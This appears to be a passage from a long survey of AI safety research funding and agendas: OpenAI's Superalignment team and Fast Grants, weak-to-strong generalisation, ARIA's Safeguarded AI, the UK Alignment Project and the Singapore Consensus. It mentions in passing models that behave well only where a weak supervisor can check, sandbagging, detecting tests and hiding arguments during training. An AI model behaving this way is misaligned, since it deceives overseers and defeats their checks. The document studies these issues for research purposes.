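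OpenAI published neither its total computing power nor the team's share, so outsiders couldn't check the pledge. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that insiders couldn't either. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn that the team never received close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

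Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and stopped working at the company once Altman returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. In May 2024, ten months into the four-year project, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

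### The Fast Grants

The Superalignment team's call for proposals outlasted the team itself. In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million to outside researchers through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, with Schmidt apparently supplying at least half. Universities, nonprofits and individuals could ask for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

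OpenAI's three main topics were interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation. Interpretability, including a possible lie detector for AI, was already on Open Philanthropy's 2021 list, and scalable oversight was close to that list's topic of human feedback. Weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a capable model behaves after training by a less capable supervisor, was new. OpenAI also named a looser group of topics that included honesty, adversarial robustness and evaluations.

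About 2,700 applicants sent proposals and 50 won grants, according to the University of Virginia. The Future of Life Institute received about a ninth as many proposals in 2015. If OpenAI spent the whole $10 million, the average award was $200,000, a little above the Future of Life Institute's average and less than a third of Open Philanthropy's in its 2021 call. Yu Meng of the University of Virginia received exactly $200,000, partly to compare training data from people with data generated by AI.

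OpenAI particularly wanted newcomers and required no experience in alignment. By Myers's estimates, $200,000 is unlikely to make an established scientist move far from their existing subject, but a doctoral student hasn't settled on one yet. University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) describes an award that funds Constantin Venhoff's doctorate on mechanistic interpretability, in a group known mainly for computer vision. In 2025 Venhoff and his supervisor Philip Torr, with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, published a way to find and adjust the internal signals behind behaviors such as backtracking in models that reason step by step. Venhoff's research agenda formed the core of the proposal, so he had the idea before the grant, but the grant may have determined whether he could spend a doctorate on it.

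OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of the 50 winners, so outsiders can't count their papers or work out how many of the winners were really new to the field.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Nobody could experiment on superhuman AI in 2023, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach. Their measure of success was performance gap recovered:

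PGR = (student's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's ceiling − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the student trained on its labels gets 75%, and the strong model trained on correct answers gets 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than the weak model, and 1 means it did as well as the strong model trained on correct answers. PGR doesn't show how large the gap between those two models was, so a student that scores 89%, between a weak model at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, also gets 0.5.

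Burns and colleagues hoped the student would not simply copy its teacher's errors, because a large model has already learned a great deal from text. Such a model can probably tell whether a film review is favourable, so the labels only have to specify that task. The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, all now several generations old.

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Best remedy |
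|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
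| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training on the conversations without the preferences: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

The remedy for language questions adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises. In simplified form,

L = (1 − α) · D(student, weak label) + α · D(student, student's own best guess)

where D measures disagreement and α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. If the weak model labels a review "unfavourable" and the student is already fairly sure it is favourable, the first term pulls the student towards the label and the second towards its own view. With a large enough α, it keeps its view.

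The term helps only if the student's confident predictions are better than the teacher's, as they usually are for film reviews. But a system with aims of its own might confidently disagree with its supervisor, and the term would then strengthen the disagreement. That seems to me the main reason not to read the 80% as progress on superintelligence.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Future systems may be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could learn to imitate human judges, including their errors, more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model. GPT-4 had also read a lot of human text about the tasks, while a superhuman system's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text. To test the second worry, the team had an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervise a vision model pretrained without labels. The vision model still did much better than AlexNet,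 which offers limited reassurance.

The poor result on ChatGPT preferences matters more because that task is a standard step in training real assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that the usual method of training on human feedback would probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work.

### After May 2024

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and said his new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research, which made up much of OpenAI's plan. Collin Burns also joined Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped to launch the grants, had already left OpenAI, which reportedly fired him (Fortune, 2024). He later started an investment fund. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of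 highly capable future systems had left by August 2024.

Some of the team's research came out after the team ended. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) thanks Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". It describes models trained to point out mistakes in code. Reviewers preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when a person worked with them. In June 2024, Leo Gao, who stayed at OpenAI, published a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million dictionary entries.

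OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation to keep them from being isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The code critics partly support OpenAI's case, since they found errors in data used to train ChatGPT. But Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said the company would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones, which is a change in research priority as well as in department. OpenAI also closed two later teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

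Weak-to-strong generalisation outlasted the OpenAI team that named it. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda mostly from Tsinghua University, made it a main heading, although it called OpenAI's study "very preliminary". *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) used the set-up to look for deception. It gave the strong model two conflicting goals, such as being helpful and being harmless, and found that the model could behave well in areas its weak supervisor knew about and badly in areas the supervisor didn't. This tended to get worse as the gap in ability between the two models grew.

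Theorists then worked out when the student should beat its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and their disagreement, measured the same way, is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. So a student that copies its teacher perfectly gains nothing, and long training on weak labels can do harm. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that two popular approaches, training directly on the weak labels and having the strong model improve the labels first, both leave an error that a better but impractical method would remove.

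Researchers kept publishing on weak-to-strong generalization. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) tries to clean up the weak model's output before the strong model learns from it, and *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies what the strong model's earlier training contributes. Work on OpenAI's first goal has also continued. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which cites the 2023 announcement, has AI systems work on known failures, but the hard part of the original plan was dealing with failures that nobody had characterised.

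I doubt that the Fast Grants explain much of this. The paper probably did more for the topic than the $10 million, because OpenAI had released its code and the experiment works with any weaker and stronger model. A university group could start without a grant or human volunteers.

### Three calls in 2026

OpenAI turned to outside researchers again in April 2026 with a Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) described as a pilot. A joint call for research on systems of many AI agents followed. Its sponsors included Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation between AI systems. In August, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered credits for work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

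| Call | Support | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, computing and mentors from September 2026 to February 2027 | Evaluations, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of agents, severe misuse |
| Thinking Machines grants | Up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service | Making open models safer to release, how alignment fails, measuring and forecasting risk |
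| Multi-agent safety | Up to $10 million in all; up to $1 million a project, for one to two years | Test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, agent infrastructure, oversight and control |

OpenAI's list differs the most from its predecessor. It doesn't mention superintelligence, interpretability or weak-to-strong generalisation, although OpenAI says its priorities include other topics. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) connected the priorities with concern about systems that take many steps on their own. OpenAI was selling such systems, so it had an immediate need for ways to supervise them. A fellowship of less than five months, with a paper, benchmark or dataset due at the end, is better suited to such problems than to the question that OpenAI in 2023 gave itself four years to answer.

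OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after the *New Yorker* published its investigation of the company's treatment of safety. The fellowship already had dates, workspace in Berkeley and an application form, so OpenAI had probably planned it before that morning, although the timing looks bad.

Thinking Machines' list is the most closely tied to its company's products. The company had just released the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, and Tinker is its service for fine-tuning, or further training, such models. Anyone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it, and may remove its safeguards on purpose or by accident. The list therefore covers safeguards that survive further training, ways to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a released model, and the reasons narrow training sometimes spoils a model's behaviour generally. Owain Evans, one of the 2015 grantees,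 helped discover this last effect, called emergent misalignment, in models trained to write insecure code.

Credits cost the issuing company little and bring it users, but they are still useful here because most of these experiments consist of fine-tuning. It is somewhat awkward that they come from Thinking Machines, whose founder, Mira Murati, was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2024. Kahn's sources said she was involved in the decisions to refuse the Superalignment team more chips.

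Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) justifies the joint call on the grounds that millions of agents from different organisations will soon communicate and trade with one another, while most safety tests examine one model at a time. Two shopping agents that are each safe individually could, for example, end up fixing prices. Google has a commercial interest in this research because it promotes a standard for communication between agents, and businesses won't let agents sign contracts over protocols they don't trust. One of the call's four topics is stress-testing protocols for identity, reputation and commitment.

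But the call also reflects priorities other than Google's. Schmidt Sciences had already included groups of agents in its own 2026 agenda, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* tells reviewers to consider whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. This tests whether the market, rather than the applicant, would do the work without the grant. If reviewers apply the test strictly, they should reject some of the infrastructure projects that Google would find most useful. The sponsors planned to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The money would cover ten projects at $1 million each.

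### Independence and the choice of problem

The formal terms of these programmes leave researchers fairly free. For the Fast Grants, OpenAI asked for a short email every quarter and public results at the end. It offered winners a shared chat group and office hours with its researchers. In the multi-agent call, Schmidt Sciences runs the process, companies can't lead projects, and grantees normally keep the rights to their results. However, it pays for longer projects a year at a time, and later payments depend on progress.

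Access is a bigger constraint. OpenAI's fellows receive credits for its public interface but can't use its internal systems, so they can study a released model's behaviour but not the training that produced it. The Superalignment team could use those systems. The Next Web describes the fellowship as working "at arm's length" from the company and doubts that it can replace internal research. I think the doubt is justified, because a fellow who finds a serious fault can publish it, which is valuable, but has no say in what the company trains next.

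The companies have the most influence over how the problem is defined. *Introducing Superalignment* called the alignment of superintelligence "fundamentally a machine learning problem", which leaves out the question of whether a company should build such a system at all. The three papers that inspired the multi-agent call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, all sponsors of the call. The call's guidelines exclude research aimed at advocating particular legislation, so someone who thinks the best remedy is to keep agents out of certain markets could use a grant to study the danger but not to campaign for such a rule.

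Researchers can accept a company's set-up and still reach conclusions it won't like, as *Super(ficial)-alignment* did. Thinking Machines explicitly welcomes negative results on whether safeguards can survive fine-tuning, and a convincing proof that none can would be bad news for a company that gives its models away. It is safer for companies to pay into funds they don't run. OpenAI has done this with £5.6 million for Britain's Alignment Project, according to UK AISI, the government institute behind it.

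## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and Alignment Project

Britain has two large public programmes for AI safety research, and they choose their topics in nearly opposite ways. Safeguarded AI began in 2024 with one person's plan for making advanced AI safe, and it pays teams to build parts of that plan. The Alignment Project, the fund that OpenAI paid into, began in 2025 by asking people in fields such as mathematics, economics and psychology what their subjects could contribute.

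Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme run by ARIA, a government agency modelled on DARPA. ARIA also co-sponsored the call for research on groups of AI agents. The programme's first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, had a lot of freedom on the one condition that a programme's goal must be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". He repeated this condition in his founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), *Safeguarded AI*.

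### A proof instead of a test

AI companies mostly judge a model's safety by testing it. They ask it many questions and count the unsafe answers, or have skilled people try to provoke unsafe answers. Dalrymple objected that testing can find faults but can't show that none remain, because users will try things the testers didn't. He wanted a guarantee that covers every situation the designers think plausible.

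*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components needed to guarantee that an AI system is safe. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines what may and may not happen in that model. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The paper's co-authors included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had listed formal verification among their research priorities in 2015.

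Suppose a neural network controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, which holds 100 units. In the world model, the town uses between 5 and 10 units an hour, and the pump adds 15 units an hour when it is on. The specification requires the level to stay between 20 and 100. The network runs the pump only when the level is below 40. From 40 or above, the tank loses at most 10 units in an hour, so it can't fall below 30. From below 40, it gains between 5 and 10 units. A tank that starts inside the range therefore stays inside it.

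This arithmetic covers every possible pattern of demand, whereas a year of testing would cover only one. Proving that the network runs the pump at every level below 40 is harder and takes verification software like that used by the NSF's grantees.

If a burst main drains 30 units in an hour, the proof no longer applies, because nobody put burst mains in the model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for such errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in any hour, the guarantee holds over n hours with a probability of at least

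(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.1%, that comes to about 98% for a day but only about 49% for 30 days.

In Dalrymple's plan, AI models help to draft the world model and the specification, and human experts audit both. Another AI searches for a proof, and a short, simple program checks it. People have to trust the checker, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that found the proof. He called this arrangement a gatekeeper because a system can't act in the world until it has passed the check.

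Specifications are harder to write than they look. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications requires a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that anyone comes to harm under the AI's control who would have been fine if it had done nothing. Comparing against doing nothing avoids blaming the AI for accidents that would have happened anyway, but it also allows the AI to stand by while someone it could have saved gets hurt. Someone also still has to define "harm".

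Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this becomes very difficult for a chatbot, since whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Another objection is that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI is possible, so are accurate enough models. But the plan depends on human experts auditing the model, and that AI's model might be one that no expert could audit.

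Dalrymple's largest hope was that companies and governments would agree to use the most capable AI only behind gatekeepers. He roughly estimated that they might accept this if the restraint lasted less than 15 years and safeguarded systems earned more than 5% of what unrestrained AI could.

### The teams

The 2024 plan had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train systems that could pass the checks, and applications such as balancing an electricity grid.

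ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than 15 theory teams hired to work on the tools. Most specialise in formal verification or in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and fit together. Several team leaders had already worked in this area. Alessandro Abate of Oxford had co-written the framework with Dalrymple. In 2021 he and Mirco Giacobbe, who leads a team at Birmingham, published a way to train neural networks to supply proofs of stability.

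The category theorists started further from engineering, but at least some of them have taken up its problems. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a project, published a paper on the control engineering problem of combining stability proofs for the parts of a system into a proof for the whole.

The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where a safeguarded system would help, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

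### Why ARIA changed the plan

For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) offered an £18 million grant to one organisation, with applications due on 1 October. It had already paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that he would probably choose none of them. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says the chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed on a call.

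Dalrymple cancelled the call because every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he wanted the grant to produce would soon arrive without it. Funders rarely cancel a call for this reason. The cancellation caused little disruption because ARIA hadn't yet awarded the money, though teams that had prepared proposals lost some of their effort. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

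ARIA then dropped its next call for applications in areas like power grids and supply chains. It had originally wanted to show companies a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. Companies had meanwhile made models with dangerous uses openly available, so there was less point in trying to persuade them. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

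In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it. Dalrymple had suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems, which increasingly run over the internet.

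Focusing on software is a good choice for a programme that ends in late 2027, because formal verification has its best record there. DARPA's HACMS programme produced verified components that held up when hackers attacked them on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

But the purpose has changed a great deal. Dalrymple set out to restrain powerful AI systems with proofs about what they would do. Ammann mainly wants to use AI to write software that outsiders can't break into. A verified firewall would keep out human and AI attackers, but it would not protect against an AI agent that somebody has deliberately let in. The programme still plans to work on controllers for physical systems later.

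ARIA expects AI companies to train models with its toolkit, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. But companies that want such a toolkit might build their own, so ARIA could eventually face the question that ended the machine-learning grant. Ammann is betting that existing proof software, which was designed for people, won't cope with large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. She also lists the programme's dependence on reasonably aligned AI as an open question, although the original plan tried to avoid that dependence.

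### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The Alignment Project comes from a different part of government, the AI Security Institute. Britain created the institute around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to test advanced models, and originally called it the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025. Four months later the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name.

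The British government said the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. The timing also invited suspicion, because days earlier Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president attacked heavy regulation. Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

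The reply is fair about the institute's testing of models, which had always centred on dangerous abilities, but weaker on its grants. The institute's first grant scheme, announced in 2024, funded research on how AI might disrupt whole systems such as health care and finance. Its total was about £4 million, according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*. The next scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened weeks after the renaming and offered up to £200,000 a project for work on four security challenges, including attacks on AI safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants had to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

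Alignment research did well under the institute's new name because the institute treated it as a security problem. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two goals for the Alignment Project: to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The project opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million, several times the funding of the 2024 scheme.

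### An agenda for other disciplines

The institute wanted people from outside AI, and its call, *The Alignment Project*, addressed researchers who might never have considered alignment. So the institute organised its agenda by discipline and advised readers to skip to their own. Each section restates part of the alignment problem as something that discipline already knows how to study.

| Field | What could go wrong | What researchers could work on |
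|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | People can't check the answers of a system that knows more than they do | Which forms of supervision let a weak judge reach the right answer, and which provably can't |
| Game theory and economics | A system acts strategically to get what it wants | Rules and incentives that lead strategic systems to good outcomes |
| Cryptography | A system has a backdoor, bad behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger | When a defence is possible even if nobody can detect the backdoor |
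| Learning theory | A system does well in training and acts unsafely elsewhere | How training determines behaviour in new situations |
| Cognitive science | Human judges share the same biases | Stopping a system from exploiting mistakes that people make predictably |

Some fields get far more detail than others. The institute says much of this reflects what its staff and collaborators had already worked on, and doesn't mean those areas matter more. Newcomers to complexity theory still found a long list of precise problems to work on, many of them from the institute's own research on AI debate.

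### Working through one question

Geoffrey Irving, now the institute's chief scientist, proposed AI debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three were at OpenAI. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, the judge can supervise systems with far more knowledge than any person.

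*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater wins with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. Suppose a debater argues for a false claim in 100 steps, only one of which is false. The opponent suspects the conclusion is wrong but can't tell which step fails, and the judge has time to check only one. If the opponent picks a step at random, the judge will miss the flaw 99 times in 100. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest 100-step argument looks the same.

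In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague changed the rules. One system (the prover) still breaks the claim into steps, but the other (the estimator) now gives each step a probability of being true. The prover can then challenge one estimate as too high or too low, and the two argue about that step in the same way.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If it can tell only that about one step in 100 is likely to be false, it can give each step a 99% probability of being true. The prover can't tell which step is false either, so it can't show that any estimate is badly off. Multiplying a hundred of these probabilities gives the conclusion a probability of about 37%, so the judge doesn't accept it.

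The drawback is that an honest argument with 100 fragile steps would get much the same score. The proof that this kind of debate works therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions survive small changes in the estimates. Such arguments usually need several independent pieces of evidence.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the remaining weaknesses as problems for theorists. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the institute wants to know how much this gap can shrink. The proof that a good estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers could look for natural assumptions that allow a faster algorithm, or prove the institute's guess that no faster algorithm exists in general.

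A separate problem is that pieces of evidence may not be independent. Suppose three reports each multiply the odds that a claim is true by four. Starting from even odds, they raise the odds to 64 to 1 if they are independent, but only to 4 to 1 if they all repeat a single source. An AI that supplies its own evidence could make one source look like three. Human judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

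Solving all of these problems would still not guarantee that the proofs apply to a real chatbot. The proofs concern players that have reached an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy, and nobody can be sure that training gets there. A model might also hold back its best arguments during training so that the process never rewards them.

### The first 60 projects

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans before reviewers chose 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

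By then, new backers, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, had brought the fund to £27 million. The average was £450,000 a project, or roughly $600,000, close to the average in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The British fund equals about three years of spending at that rate.

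Some of this money might have gone to similar work anyway, because Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI were already funding safety research. The institute also tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so it now takes research money from companies it has to judge.

One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, for an AI that judges how much to trust what it reads and has a separate component check its hypotheses. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the institute didn't explain in its announcement how it handled this potential conflict of interest.

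At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Theirs should sample solutions from a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict and steer. Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

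Economists won at least two grants. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received one to apply the economics of rules and information to AI. Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics (TSE) and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern share another, on misalignment and trust between people and AI, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026).

Some grants are small. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers each received $165,000 for one year, with an option for a second. One of them, Bei Jiang, will use statistical methods from other fields that deal with rare events to estimate how often language models fail in ways that ordinary tests miss.

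### Early papers

The first results came within months. *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), which acknowledges the Alignment Project's support, is the clearest product of the agenda. It replaces debate with interactive proofs, a tool from complexity theory and cryptography in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

In a standard illustration of an interactive proof, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them, and a friend claims that the colours differ. The colour-blind person puts the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. A friend who was lying would have to guess, and would get through 20 rounds about once in a million tries. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person, who acts as the verifier, can be nearly certain that the colours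 differ without being able to see the difference. A "doubly efficient" proof, the kind this paper uses, also keeps the work manageable for both the prover and the verifier. These proofs are difficult to apply to AI safety because many questions people want to ask an AI don't have the exact structure the proofs need.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) closely matches the subject of Bergemann and Morris's grant and probably came out of it. It treats an AI's ability and alignment as facts hidden from the designer who sets the rules. One application is sandbagging, in which a system pretends to be less capable than it is. If more capable systems are also better aligned, the designer can do as well as if both facts were known. This result is least useful in the case behind much of the worry about advanced AI, in which ability grows but alignment doesn't.

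*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) lists grants from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Midtraining trains a model on extra material, such as documents about how an AI should behave, between its initial training and its later fine-tuning. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published on the subject that spring, so public money was helping to pay outside researchers to test an idea that companies were already pursuing.

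Other funders also support debate research. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which came out in October 2026, cites the July paper on interactive proofs. The NSF funded the October paper, as did a Coefficient Giving grant to Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist best known for work on quantum computing. So some theorists would have turned to these questions without the British fund, though they are now building on research it paid for.

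### Did outsiders really move?

Myers found that scientists respond much more to how close a funding call is to their past work than to the money on offer. The institute's agenda addresses this cleverly by bringing the call closer to work that scientists already do. An economist, for example, can apply the methods of a whole career to a new problem. But this design also makes it easy for researchers to relabel old work to fit the call.

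The winners differ in how far the awards move them from their previous work. Some already worked on AI safety. LawZero exists to build safe AI, and the group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen includes established AI safety researchers. The Tübingen grant will pay five people to study full-time for two years whether models notice that someone is testing them, so it expands the group's safety work rather than changing its subject.

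The Stanford optimiser looks closest to existing work relabelled as safety research. Silverstein and a colleague had already developed it, and the project will test whether it trains models faster and whether it makes them safer. A company might have paid for the speed test, but probably not for the safety work, which depends on showing that predictable training also lets people steer a model away from misaligned behaviour.

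The economists and complexity theorists have the best claim to have moved into alignment research. They use familiar tools, but a model of an AI that hides its abilities is more than an auction model with the terms changed. They may not stay, since one grant and one paper require little commitment from an established professor. Younger researchers writing theses on the subject would be a better sign of a lasting move, but it is too early to count them.

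A second round would have helped to answer this by showing which grantees came back and which rejected applicants tried again. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* instead said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", with other academic grants to follow. The institute gave no reason. Theorists who took up alignment because of the first call will have to look elsewhere for their next grant, at least for now.

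## Expert priority lists: the Singapore Consensus and the IAPS survey

Britain's AI Security Institute could fund the research it asked for, but expert panels without a budget have to persuade others to fund their priorities. Two such panels' lists appeared in the spring of 2025. The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference where participants looked for topics they could all accept, while the IAPS survey asked specialists to score each topic.

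### Drafting a consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A committee of eight had already written a draft that combined the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, with research agendas from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes several rounds of changes to the draft after participants commented in writing and in person.

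The committee included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who wrote the Future of Life Institute's 2015 list with a third author, but the new group was much more international. Two committee members came from Tsinghua University, and the contributors included researchers from Chinese state laboratories and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all speaking for themselves.

The Singapore Consensus divides research into three areas. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes "uplift studies", which compare what people can do with and without an AI's help, and ways for outsiders to test a model without seeing its parameters or showing the company their tests. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying that it does. Control means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something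 goes wrong. The term is used in its broad engineering sense, so research on systems that might resist their overseers is only one part of this area.

The borders between the areas depend on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about bioweapons belongs to control if the system is the language model alone, and to development if the system includes the filter. Anyone sorting grants into the three areas would have to make that choice repeatedly.

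Song and colleagues also identified research that competitors would gain by sharing, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A company that discovers its new model could help criminals has reason to warn its rivals, but less reason to publish a better method for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model, so competitors share an interest in only part of safety testing.

### What the agreement hides

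Contributors could agree on the Singapore Consensus partly because they had to commit to little. It has no ranking, budget or timetable. It also excludes policy research, so nobody had to settle whether companies should build superintelligence. That helps explain how OpenAI staff could contribute to the same list as the head of MIRI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

People can also support the same topic for different reasons. Assessing the risk of losing control of AI is on the list, but Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on experts' disagreement about that risk over the next several years. Some think it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest chance but worry about how bad it would be. All of them could welcome better ways to assess the risk, but they would probably divide $100 million very differently.

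Some of the wording is too vague to help a funder choose between applicants. Song and colleagues wrote that studying AI's effects on society will require "nuanced analysis, interdisciplinarity, and inclusion", which almost any applicant could probably claim to offer. The phrase occurs twice in the 2026 edition, once on the same subject and once on designing AI for people with conflicting values.

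In the new edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a high level of agreement on priorities, but add that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. That is a large exception for a document about research priorities. They also acknowledge that they wrote it in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world.

### What a year of incidents changed

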